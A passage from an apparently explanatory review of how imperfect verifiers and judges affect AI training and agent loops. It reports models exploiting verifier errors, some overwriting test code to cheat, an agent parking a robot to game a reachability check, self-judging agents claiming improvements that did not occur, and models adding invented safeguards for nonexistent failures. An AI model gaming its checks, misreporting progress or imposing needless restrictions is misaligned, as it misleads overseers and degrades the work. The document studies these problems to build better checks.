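Occasional use of an accurate verifier helps, but how often it is needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that when the accurate verifier was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. For the error that caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the accurate verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct working, so the faulty verifier accepted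 everything and only the accurate verifier's verdicts still affected what they learned.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce a verifier's errors matters more than how often those errors occur. This explains most of the apparent conflict between studies such as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and others that call noisy data destructive. The favorable results mostly come from random errors, which no model can learn to produce.

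The same pattern appears with verifiers that nobody deliberately corrupted. With one AI judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge approved. With another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed. A rule-based checker also failed in a study of logic puzzles. It tested only a program-readable consequence of the rule that the model was supposed to discover, and from about step 250 the reward and the true score diverged.

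In one experiment, eight models could overwrite the code that tested them, but only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

Some errors, such as wrong entries in an answer key, are systematic but hard to exploit, because a model can't cause them by changing how it writes. It can still learn the wrong answers, especially if they are the kind of mistake it already tends to make. In a study that used a model's own wrong answers as the wrong entries, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the key was wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of it was meant to be wrong, although about 16% of the answers in that last key were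 in fact correct. The leaky test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did less harm. They inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

In another set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, either of which can turn slower learning into a permanent loss. They also left out clipping, a standard rule that limits how far one update can change an output's probability. Restoring it recovered about 6 points.

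### Gains from random rewards

In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though such rewards have a J of zero and should teach a model nothing. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

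Researchers disagree about why random rewards produce gains. The original study attributes the gains to clipping, which it argues can strengthen habits a model already has. Qwen, for example, tends to reason in code, which helps with mathematics. A later study argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and found that random rewards also improved models from other families.

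*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that neither model had seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

*Mirage or Method?* argues that what matters is how good the model already is at the task, and that prior exposure isn't the whole explanation. In its experiments, both models improved on some kinds of logic problem even with random rewards.

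An experiment by Lv and colleagues also suggests that training can bring out abilities a model already has. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases typical of careful reasoning and never checked its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the result of training with accurate verdicts. Accuracy then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

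Whatever the explanation, a Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the verifier used to train it was good enough, because almost any reward seems to produce such a gain. This especially weakens Lv and colleagues' main result. It hardly affects the findings of Egashira and colleagues, who generated new problems, used two model families and found large drops as well as gains.

It also affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for long tasks that agents carry out with tools. Current frontier models are far stronger than the ones in these experiments, which could make them better at learning from a noisy verifier but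 also better at finding errors to exploit in it.

### When a model writes the tests

In the experiments so far, the model under training could learn from its verifier's mistakes. In another common loop, a strong model writes programming problems, solutions and tests, and a weaker model trains on the solutions that pass. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) varied the tests in such a loop in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the material. The researchers selected 70,000 solutions for each setting, added a fixed set of existing programming data, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times.

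Better tests produced a better model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the simplest tests from the problem description alone. Giving it a candidate solution and those tests as well, and asking it to cover the cases the tests missed, raised the trained model's average score on six benchmarks by 3 points. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added another point.

Adding a second test of the same quality to each problem raised the score by about 3 points, but using three or four tests lowered it again. The stricter filter removed a larger share of the hard problems, which were needed for training. In a separate comparison, training data with more hard problems beat data with more easy ones by 6 points, even though a solution had to pass only 60% of its tests.

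Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests also worked better than requiring 100%. An AI judge that picked one solution per problem without running any tests did about as well as the better test suites. Gureja and colleagues report that these looser methods gained 2 to 4 points. But lowering the threshold helps only when the tests are good. On one of the harder benchmarks, a 70% threshold raised the score by about a point with the improved tests but lowered it by half a point with the simplest ones.

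A model can learn more from programs that fail some of their tests because many of the tests were bad. Programmers reviewed 300 Python samples and wrote their own tests. Of the solutions that had failed the machine-written tests, 49% passed the programmers' tests. Overall, the two sets of verdicts agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Of the machine-written tests, 21% were both correct and complete, and 54% were correct but missed cases.

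Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues compared training on two sets of solutions to the same 41,000 problems. Training on solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average gave a score 3 points higher than training on solutions that passed 5%.

The weaker model in this loop only copies solutions, and nobody trains DeepSeek-V3 to pass the tests, so neither model can learn to produce wrong solutions that the tests accept. This is probably why looser thresholds were safe here. With reinforcement learning on the same tests, a looser threshold would let more wrong solutions pass, and the model could learn to produce them.

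### Why accuracy before training predicts little

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs roughly predicts how well training will go. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Lv and colleagues also trained models to answer open-ended questions, using scoring models of different accuracy, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The model trained with 85% accurate scores won only 4 percentage points more often than it lost against the model trained with 75% accurate scores. The margin was 25 points against the model trained with 65% accurate scores.

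Finer differences in accuracy are much less useful for predicting training results. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A model for scoring reasoning steps withstood deliberate attacks before training, but the model trained on its scores still learned to exploit it.

In the clearest example, Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted approximate answers, whether too high or too low, and then restricted it to errors in one direction. The restricted verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, so its J was higher, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the restriction pushed the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating. With both verifiers, the false positive rate rose close to 100% during training, so the initial rate was a poor guide to the rate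 later on.

A verifier can also get worse because the model gets better, as Iyengar's results for HumanEval's tests suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for an AI judge without an answer key. The judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. A loop that moves on to harder problems as it improves would therefore reject more of its good candidates and accept more of its bad ones.

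These measurements compare different generators rather than following one model through training. For checkers with an answer key, Gupta and Joshi treat the shift during training as a hypothesis, and the false positives in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* didn't become more common. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle's score next to the reward. Where no program can act as the oracle, people have to judge at least a sample of the outputs.

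## Experiments with agent loops: who judges, and what the judge can see

When an agent edits a website, a codebase or its own tools, each accepted change has to be better than no change, but the judge may not be able to see the evidence for that. For example, whether a new signup page works depends on what visitors do, which the judge can't learn from the page's text.

### One agent, three evaluators

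Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a small web app with a landing page, marketing text and a series of signup steps, and asked it to increase signups. A program measured whether the page had a clear call to action, how large that call to action was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was, and used these to calculate how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so chance couldn't make a good change look bad. The agent had no access to this program, and the researchers tested the barrier before every run.

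In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. The system undid rejected ones and gave the agent the reason. The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same, and only the evaluator differed:

- **The agent itself.** The loop relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- **A stronger AI judge.** It read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that attractive additions can bloat a page and reduce signups.
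- **An outside measure.** It accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups did not rise in 56% of them.

| | Agent itself | AI judge | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of accepted changes that didn't help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
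| Share of real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Signups at the best point (average) | 95 | 100 | 113 |
| Signups at the end (average) | 77 | 87 | 113 |

The outside measure has zero errors by definition, because the same simulator made the decisions and checked them. The findings are the errors of the other two evaluators.

All three loops improved on the starting average of 33 signups, since the original page had obvious faults. In one self-judged run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the headline and call to action, and dropped a verification step. These changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added social proof (evidence that other people use the product), an email field and a customer testimonial. Each addition reduced signups, and the run ended at 91, although the agent had accepted six changes as improvements.

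The AI judge did better, but the sample was small. It accepted 5 of the 8 real improvements and 4 of the 10 changes that didn't help, and all four of those reduced signups. That gives a Youden's index (J) of about 0.23. In their discussion, Park and Choi call the judge's verdicts "effectively independent" of whether signups rose, which is too strong for a J of 0.23. But picking nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about a third of the time, so the data can't show that the judge was better than chance.

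The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It approved a styled header with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, and those would have added 15 and 16 signups. The judge could determine the page's size and the length of its text, but it could not determine how much either mattered to these visitors, and its record of past verdicts didn't include what had happened to signups.

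### When success is visible in the work

If missing information caused these errors, they should disappear on a task where the judge can see everything it needs. Park and Choi tested this with a control task, giving every evaluator a written list of five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The same AI judge made no errors on this task. After the page met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording, and the judge rejected those edits because they added nothing. The self-judged loop still accepted every change, half of which brought no improvement.

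The control shows that the judge could read the files and apply a known standard. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of what the judge knows, because counting form fields is also easier than predicting how people behave. A cleaner test would keep the signup task and tell the judge how strongly each property of the page affects signups.

With the outside measure, the agent also saw how many signups each change gained or lost, which might have helped it think of better changes. To test this, the researchers ran another variant that returned only "accept" or "reject". Its three runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 signups (average 110), compared with 130, 117 and 92 (average 113) when the agent saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correct accept decisions, though three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the numbers.

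The experiment used only one agent model, one judge model and one main task. Across the judge's three runs, the share of accepted changes that didn't help ranged from 33% to 67%, so the 44% average is very imprecise. The average also depends on the simulator. The researchers chose its four properties and their weights, and those choices meant that decorative additions often hurt. If social proof had attracted simulated visitors, as it might attract real ones, the judge would have looked better. Park and Choi respond that online experiments regularly show experts' ideas failing, about two-thirds of the time by some reports. Those experiments make it believable that the judge accepts many changes that don't help, but they don't confirm how many.

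The simulator was also a proxy. In one run, the agent removed the email verification step, and the judge objected that this would only add unverified signups. The change scored a gain of 7 in the simulator, so the judge's objection counted as an error, but a real business might well have agreed with the judge.

Park and Choi designed the experiment after observing a real web service whose agent ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop rewarded new analysis and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is a single case with no comparison group, but a clear example of a plateau that would not show in a loop's own records.

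### Judging ability and access to evidence

A judge can fail because it reasons badly about the evidence or because the evidence doesn't settle the question. Both problems may produce similar error rates, but using a better model as the judge helps only with bad reasoning.

Suppose a judge can see only whether a page looks simple after a change, which is true for 70% of helpful changes and 50% of harmful ones. Accepting every change that leaves the page looking simple gives a J of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. No judge, however capable, can do better with the same evidence, because some helpful and harmful changes look identical to it. If the evidence is distributed the same way for good and bad candidates, J is zero for every judge that relies on it.

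Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on a larger scale by changing only what AI judges were shown. The most expensive of their three judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On claims that had to agree with a source text, the best judge had a J of about 0.17 without the source, while the worst had a J of 0.55 with it. In one example from another dataset, an assistant searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages it found didn't include it. A judge that saw only this cautious answer approved it all three times. When the judge also saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot, it flagged the error.

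The researchers then had a system revise its answers using a judge's feedback. The answers initially met 84% of the user's constraints. Feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task lowered this to 70%, while telling the system to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. A correct list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. Hiding the whole task from the judge is unusually harsh, but a judge that saw the request without its constraints lowered the score nearly as much. The measured differences are more convincing than the theory behind them. Of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance and tested, only 32 met their targets.

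More evidence doesn't always help a judge. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary alongside the original news article, the judge lost most of the precision it had gained from the article. The most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful for finding errors as the whole source.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends evaluators that look for missing evidence themselves by running code, inspecting files and databases, or looking up facts. This works if the evidence already exists. Evidence about a new signup page may not exist until people have used it, so the loop has to try the change and wait.

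An evaluator with full access to the facts can still measure the wrong thing. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents spent 123 rounds trying to teach a simulated robot to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. The evaluator could read the simulator's internal state, but for much of the run it counted any target within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot so that the target was exactly on the edge of the sphere, where the arm couldn't grasp it. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

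Correcting the evaluator sometimes produced rapid progress. Once it reported that the condiments weren't visible from any camera, the agent stopped refining its guesses about their location and developed a way to look around. But people had to make 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests, memory and instructions, about two for every change the loop accepted. Nobody had to approve individual changes, but the loop still depended on people to keep its verifier accurate. This was a single long run without a comparison, so it can't show how much a better evaluator would have helped.

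### A judge the loop never trains against

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if it covers only conditions that the loop already knows. Huang, Wan and colleagues studied this in *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) with policies, which are models that control a robot or a car. In each round, the policy practised, the loop's own judge selected the best attempts or driving plans, and training on these produced a new policy. Somebody or something then had to decide whether to replace the old policy with the new one.

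The researchers added a sealed judge, whose test conditions, scoring and schedule are hidden from the training process. (*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) has a similar requirement, that the improvement procedure can't read, train on or modify its independent evaluator.) When the loop reports a larger gain than the sealed judge finds, the difference has two parts:

reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − sealed gain)

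A better judge can reduce the first part, judge error, but the second, the transfer gap, remains even if the loop measures its own data perfectly.

In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to put groceries in a basket, the problem was judge error. A classifier judged from the final camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. In one round it accepted 65 of 196 failures, many of which looked like successes because the gripper was still holding the object at the basket's edge. The largest general-purpose vision model the researchers tried as a judge accepted only 3% of those failures, but it rejected 31% of the true successes across all recorded attempts.

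In the driving experiments, the transfer gap was the main problem. The loop used recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed judge used 16,685 frames from Boston. In three runs that started from a published model, new policies scored about 0.05 higher on the loop's own test frames, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.08 to 0.11 lower in Boston. Even with the true scores on its own frames, the loop would have accepted 8 of these 15 policies, and all 8 were worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unused recordings from the original three cities, so the new city wasn't the main cause.

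Huang and colleagues also prove that no decision rule limited to the loop's data can detect this gap. The same data could arise in two worlds, one where the new policy is better on unseen conditions and one where it is worse. Because the rule has the same input in both, it accepts the policy with the same probability, p. Its true and false positive rates are then both p, so J is zero.

### Testing whether to keep an update

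The sealed judge still has to decide from a limited number of trials. It runs the old and new policies under the same conditions and records the difference in score. After at least ten pairs of runs, it calculates an interval for the average gain and updates it after each further pair. The loop keeps the new policy if the whole interval is above zero and rejects it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise, it continues testing until the budget runs out, then rolls back the new policy if the result is still undecided.

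An ordinary 95% interval isn't suitable for this, because checking it repeatedly raises the chance of a false gain. The researchers instead use an interval based on betting. It assigns each possible value of the true average gain an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that value as results arrive. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval excludes every value whose gambler has reached $20, so the true value has at least a 95% chance of staying inside it the whole time, however often anyone checks.

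This guarantee requires test conditions that are independent of the new policy, so the judge has to be sealed. If training could adapt to the test conditions, the test might certify a gain that exists only under those conditions. The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a loop that makes 100 decisions could make up to five errors on average. The scheme by Wu and colleagues described earlier is stricter, because its 5% limit covers all attempts combined.

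The researchers checked the test on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew from the full set of Boston frames. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses, and none of the five pairs that were nearly equal. A simpler method, which read 50 recordings once and then decided, accepted almost as many gains with less than half as much data. But the sequential test's error limit holds even if nobody decides in advance how much data to use.

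In a driving loop that did produce real gains, the score in Boston rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the sealed judge decided which changes to accept, and to 0.649 when the loop's own critic decided. The critic mostly erred by rejecting improvements. Of 11 clear gains over the starting policy, it accepted one, while the sealed judge accepted all 11. A test using true scores on the loop's own frames scored higher still, at 0.689. The loop's gains transferred to Boston, but the sealed judge left many of the smaller ones undecided. A sealed judge can therefore slow a loop down when the loop's own data are a good guide to performance elsewhere.

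It also made little difference in the robot-arm experiments. The final policies' success rates rose by an average of 18 percentage points with the sealed judge and 21 with the classifier. On new starting positions, the gains fell to 6 and 2 points. The sealed judge's results are evidence of a gain only under the kind of conditions it tests.

Trials on real hardware are slow, so a strict test is hard to satisfy. The researchers compared two versions of a published driving model on a full-size van, with a safety driver who didn't know which version was in control. On the main route, the version with further training got further into a curve in all six pairs of trials, by about 10 meters on average, although neither version completed the route. The sequential test was still undecided after those six pairs, so the loop's rule would have rolled back the update.

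### Safeguards against failures that never happened

A loop that edits its own tools can also accept unnecessary changes. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of a simple board game and a menu of safeguards they could add to a game-playing agent. One safeguard blocked "special-rule" violations. The game had no such rule for the recorded moves to break, and the records marked every move as legal, so the right response was to add nothing.

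Five models made 60 proposals for each set of records. When the records had no pattern, none of the 60 included the special-rule safeguard. When some games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 did, usually with the explanation that repeating a square broke a rule. One model made 11 of the 15. Other patterns, such as moves that all used the same column, never led to the safeguard, probably because they don't resemble a familiar rule. The models also stopped inventing this rule when the instructions no longer implied that there were failures to fix, or when the researchers added a note that the rules were complete.

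Here the models had the evidence and reasoned badly about it. Whether the mistake lasted depended on the accept rule. The researchers ran a loop for four rounds in which models could only add safeguards, and tried three rules, each in 60 runs:

| A safeguard is accepted if | Runs that added the invented safeguard | Runs that added both real fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't fall | 11 of 60 | No failures to fix |
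| The score rises | 2 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| It removes a real failure that the model cites | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The score was the share of games without a failure. The score was already perfect in the first test, and a safeguard that does nothing can't lower it. The other two tests used records with real failures. Requiring a higher score blocked the invented safeguard when it was proposed alone, but in two runs a model proposed it together with real fixes, and the combined change passed.

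Under the third rule, the model had to name a game for each safeguard, and a program checked that the game contained a failure that the safeguard would fix. One model cited a repeated square as a failure, but this was legal. Another cited a real failure, a garbled move, but the special-rule safeguard wouldn't have fixed it. The program rejected the safeguard both times.

The zero follows from the design, since the records contained no violation a model could correctly cite. With only two cases under the second rule, the experiment also can't show how much the citation matters in practice. Asking for evidence didn't keep out either real fix in any of the 60 runs, which is more informative than the zero.

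In this game, the invented safeguard was harmless because it never blocked a legal move. In working software, a similar safeguard could slow the system down or block legitimate actions, and a loop that only adds would never remove it. The citation rule also has a drawback that couldn't show up in the game. It excludes every precaution against a failure that hasn't happened yet, including sensible ones such as a defense against a known type of attack. Wang and colleagues had a program that could determine with certainty whether a failure was real. Where no such program exists, somebody has to judge the cited evidence.

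## Evidence from working systems: what automatic scores miss and where work waits for people

AI laboratories and software projects face that problem every day, because no program can judge whether much of their models' work is good. The laboratories choose which numbers to publish, so their figures call for more caution than results from a controlled experiment. But these figures come from loops that run for months and produce far more than people can read, conditions that small experiments rarely reproduce.

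### Where people fix the score in advance

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats every time it releases a model. Claude receives the training code for a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

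A timer and a set of checks determine whether each attempt is accepted here, so nobody has to read the attempts. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs have not become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold speed-up because each model started from the same code.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents a research problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it recovers:

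share recovered = (method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

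People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents also worked for 800 hours, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80. The result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", which looks like the transfer gap that Huang and colleagues measured in driving policies. The essay doesn't explain the poor transfer, but trying things against a single score for so long may have favored methods that suited the models in the experiment.

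Another, more basic difference from the real problem is that the researchers had the correct answers and could use them to compute the score. People who need a weak model to supervise a stronger one usually won't have those answers, so they can't run the same loop.

### What maintainers see that tests don't

In ordinary software work, the usual fixed score is a test suite. METR's study of test-passing patches, cited earlier, is the most direct measurement of what such a score misses. It found that maintainers would reject about half of those patches. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. On average across five models, the share of issues resolved was 35 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers.

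Part of that difference exists because the maintainers also rejected some good changes. METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the human-written patches described earlier. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time therefore counts as succeeding 50% of the time. After this correction, the difference is 24 points.

The correction treats the maintainers as a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.68 and a false positive rate of zero. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the changes were good, and the corrected difference would be too small. The human-written changes can't show how often maintainers accept bad changes, because all of them were good enough to merge. But it may be rare. The maintainers also reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the tests,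 covering 27 issues, and approved a change for only one issue.

METR considers that one case a test error. Either way, these tests seem to err mostly by accepting too much, as did the test suites that Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

Maintainers had different reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. These faults call for different remedies. Adding the project's conventions to a loop's instructions can often prevent poor style, but a change that passes the tests without fixing the problem shows that the tests are incomplete. A loop that trains only on test results gets no signal about any of these faults. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than its predecessor, but many of the extra changes that passed had poor code quality. GPT-5's code quality was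 substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also found that the test pass rate was rising about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, which would mean that the benchmark was becoming less informative. That finding is weak, because when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

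The changes were also small, with human-written versions averaging about 17 lines. METR (2025) reported an earlier study of tasks whose human-written versions averaged more than 500 lines, in which an agent's code often passed every test but "very rarely passed manual review". That study covered only 18 tasks and one model, but a longer change plausibly has more room for faults that no test covers.

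### Turning a maintainer's standard into a score

All of these agents date from 2024 and 2025, and models have since come close to the maximum score on the benchmark that METR used. Cognition, which makes coding agents, presents a replacement in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The new benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change, not just whether the change works. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades a change with tests that the agent can't see and a maintainer's rubric covering correct behavior, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

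Its tasks differ from those in METR's study, so a model's score on it can't directly show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements has narrowed since 2025.

FrontierCode has people do their work before any attempts are graded. At 40 hours each, 100 tasks take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, but the benchmark can then grade any number of attempts without a maintainer. This suits a benchmark, which reuses the same tasks. It is less useful for a project's daily work, where most changes are new and nobody has spent 40 hours deciding what a good one would look like.

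For daily work, Anthropic uses a less labor-intensive measure. A Claude model reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The increase is too large to dismiss, and Anthropic also finds that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem during the session. If an engineer accepts a plausible change with a hidden bug, the session counts as a success. Fewer corrections therefore don't always mean fewer mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people misjudged more programs after training had adapted a model to human-like verdicts.

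### When review becomes the slowest step

Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic reports that, as a result, "human code review has become a new bottleneck".

The company relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If that part used to take up a share a of the time, and it now runs s times faster, then

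overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/s]

Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours to review. If AI makes the writing 12 times faster, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.5, a speed-up of 3.2 times. Even if the writing took no time at all, the two hours of review would limit the speed-up to 4 times. If the writing takes half an hour but the AI's version is longer and takes four hours to review, the total is 4.5 hours, a speed-up of only 1.8 times.

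Similar delays have appeared outside Anthropic's codebase. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, the model found more than ten thousand serious security flaws. Anthropic says the slow step in cyber defense is now repairing flaws rather than finding them. Code volume is also growing. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Nobody reviews most commits individually, but reviewers now have to choose among many more.

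Anthropic has responded partly by automating review. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes and looks for bugs and security flaws before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It would have wrongly accepted the other two-thirds or so of these harmful changes, which is a high false positive rate, but these bugs were unusually hard to catch and had already got past the checks that existed at the time. The essay doesn't include the rate of false alarms, which matters because an engineer has to look into each one.

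### A queue in numbers

Amdahl's law describes how long one piece of work takes. When work arrives continuously, the slowest step also determines how much gets done in a day.

In an invented example, a loop produces 1,000 candidate changes a day, of which 10% are good. Reviewers can judge 20 a day, and we assume for now that they never make mistakes. If they pick candidates at random, they find 2 good changes a day. An automatic filter with the same rates as the earlier example verifier, T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, would pass 90 good changes and 180 bad ones. If the reviewers picked only from those, a third of what they read would be good, and they would find 6.7 good changes a day.

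| Set-up | Candidates awaiting review each day | Share that are good | Good changes found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Filter with T = 0.9, F = 0.2 | 270 | 33% | 6.7 |
| Same filter, 10,000 candidates a day | 2,700 | 33% | 6.7 |
| Same filter, 40 reviews a day | 270 | 33% | 13.3 |
| Filter with T = 1, F = 0.2 | 280 | 36% | 7.1 |
| Filter with T = 0.9, F = 0.1 | 180 | 50% | 10.0 |
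| Filter with T = 0.3, F = 0.01 | 39 | 77% | 15.4 |

Generating ten times as many candidates adds nothing, because the reviewers still read 20 a day and a third of those are still good. As long as the filter passes more than the reviewers can read, the result is

good changes per day = reviews per day × pT / [pT + (1−p)F]

The fraction is the same ceiling that limits repeated sampling, so again the ratio F/T matters rather than the difference T − F. This is why the filter in the last row more than doubles the number of good changes that the reviewers find, even though it throws away 70% of the good changes and has a Youden's index (J) of only 0.29, compared with 0.7 for the example verifier. Without the filter, the reviewers had no time to read most of the good changes.

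A very strict filter is a mistake when candidates are scarce. If the loop produced only 100 candidates a day, the strict filter would pass about four, and the reviewers would find three good changes and then have nothing left to review. The example verifier would pass 27, more than they could read, and they would still find 6.7. If a strict filter consistently rejects one kind of good change, such as an unusual design, the reviewers will never see any, so the loss is hidden from them.

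With the example verifier, the queue grows by 250 unread candidates every day. If reviewers take the oldest first, a change that arrives after ten days waits 125 days for review, and by then the code it was meant to improve has probably changed.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and a growing backlog puts pressure on them to hurry. Suppose they approve 68% of good changes, as METR's maintainers did, and 10% of bad ones. With the example verifier, they let in about 4.5 good and 1.3 bad changes a day. If each bad change cancels half the benefit of a good one, as in the earlier illustration of lasting changes, daily progress is equivalent to 3.9 good changes. Now suppose the reviewers read twice as fast and therefore approve 40% of bad changes. They let in 9.1 good and 10.7 bad changes a day. Daily progress falls slightly, to 3.7, even though the number of merged changes more than triples and the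 backlog grows more slowly.

### What eight times as much code implies

The eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic shows that human review hasn't held merging to its old rate. If review strictly limited output, the increase would have required engineers to spend far more time on review, read much less carefully or leave more of it to the automatic reviewer. An engineer who spent a tenth of the working day on review in 2024 would need 80% of it to read eight times as much code at the same speed. Anthropic's essay doesn't say how engineers divided their time, so it's unclear what happened to the quality of review.

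Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used the same figure to estimate how much more research each person produces. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half.

If coding and researchers' other work were useful only in fixed proportion, even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code. It would free the half of each researcher's time that goes to coding, which would let them do twice as much of their other work. Kwa concludes that an eightfold increase in code rules out so strict a bottleneck.

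In a standard economic model that lets each kind of work partly make up for a shortage of the other, output rises by

M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

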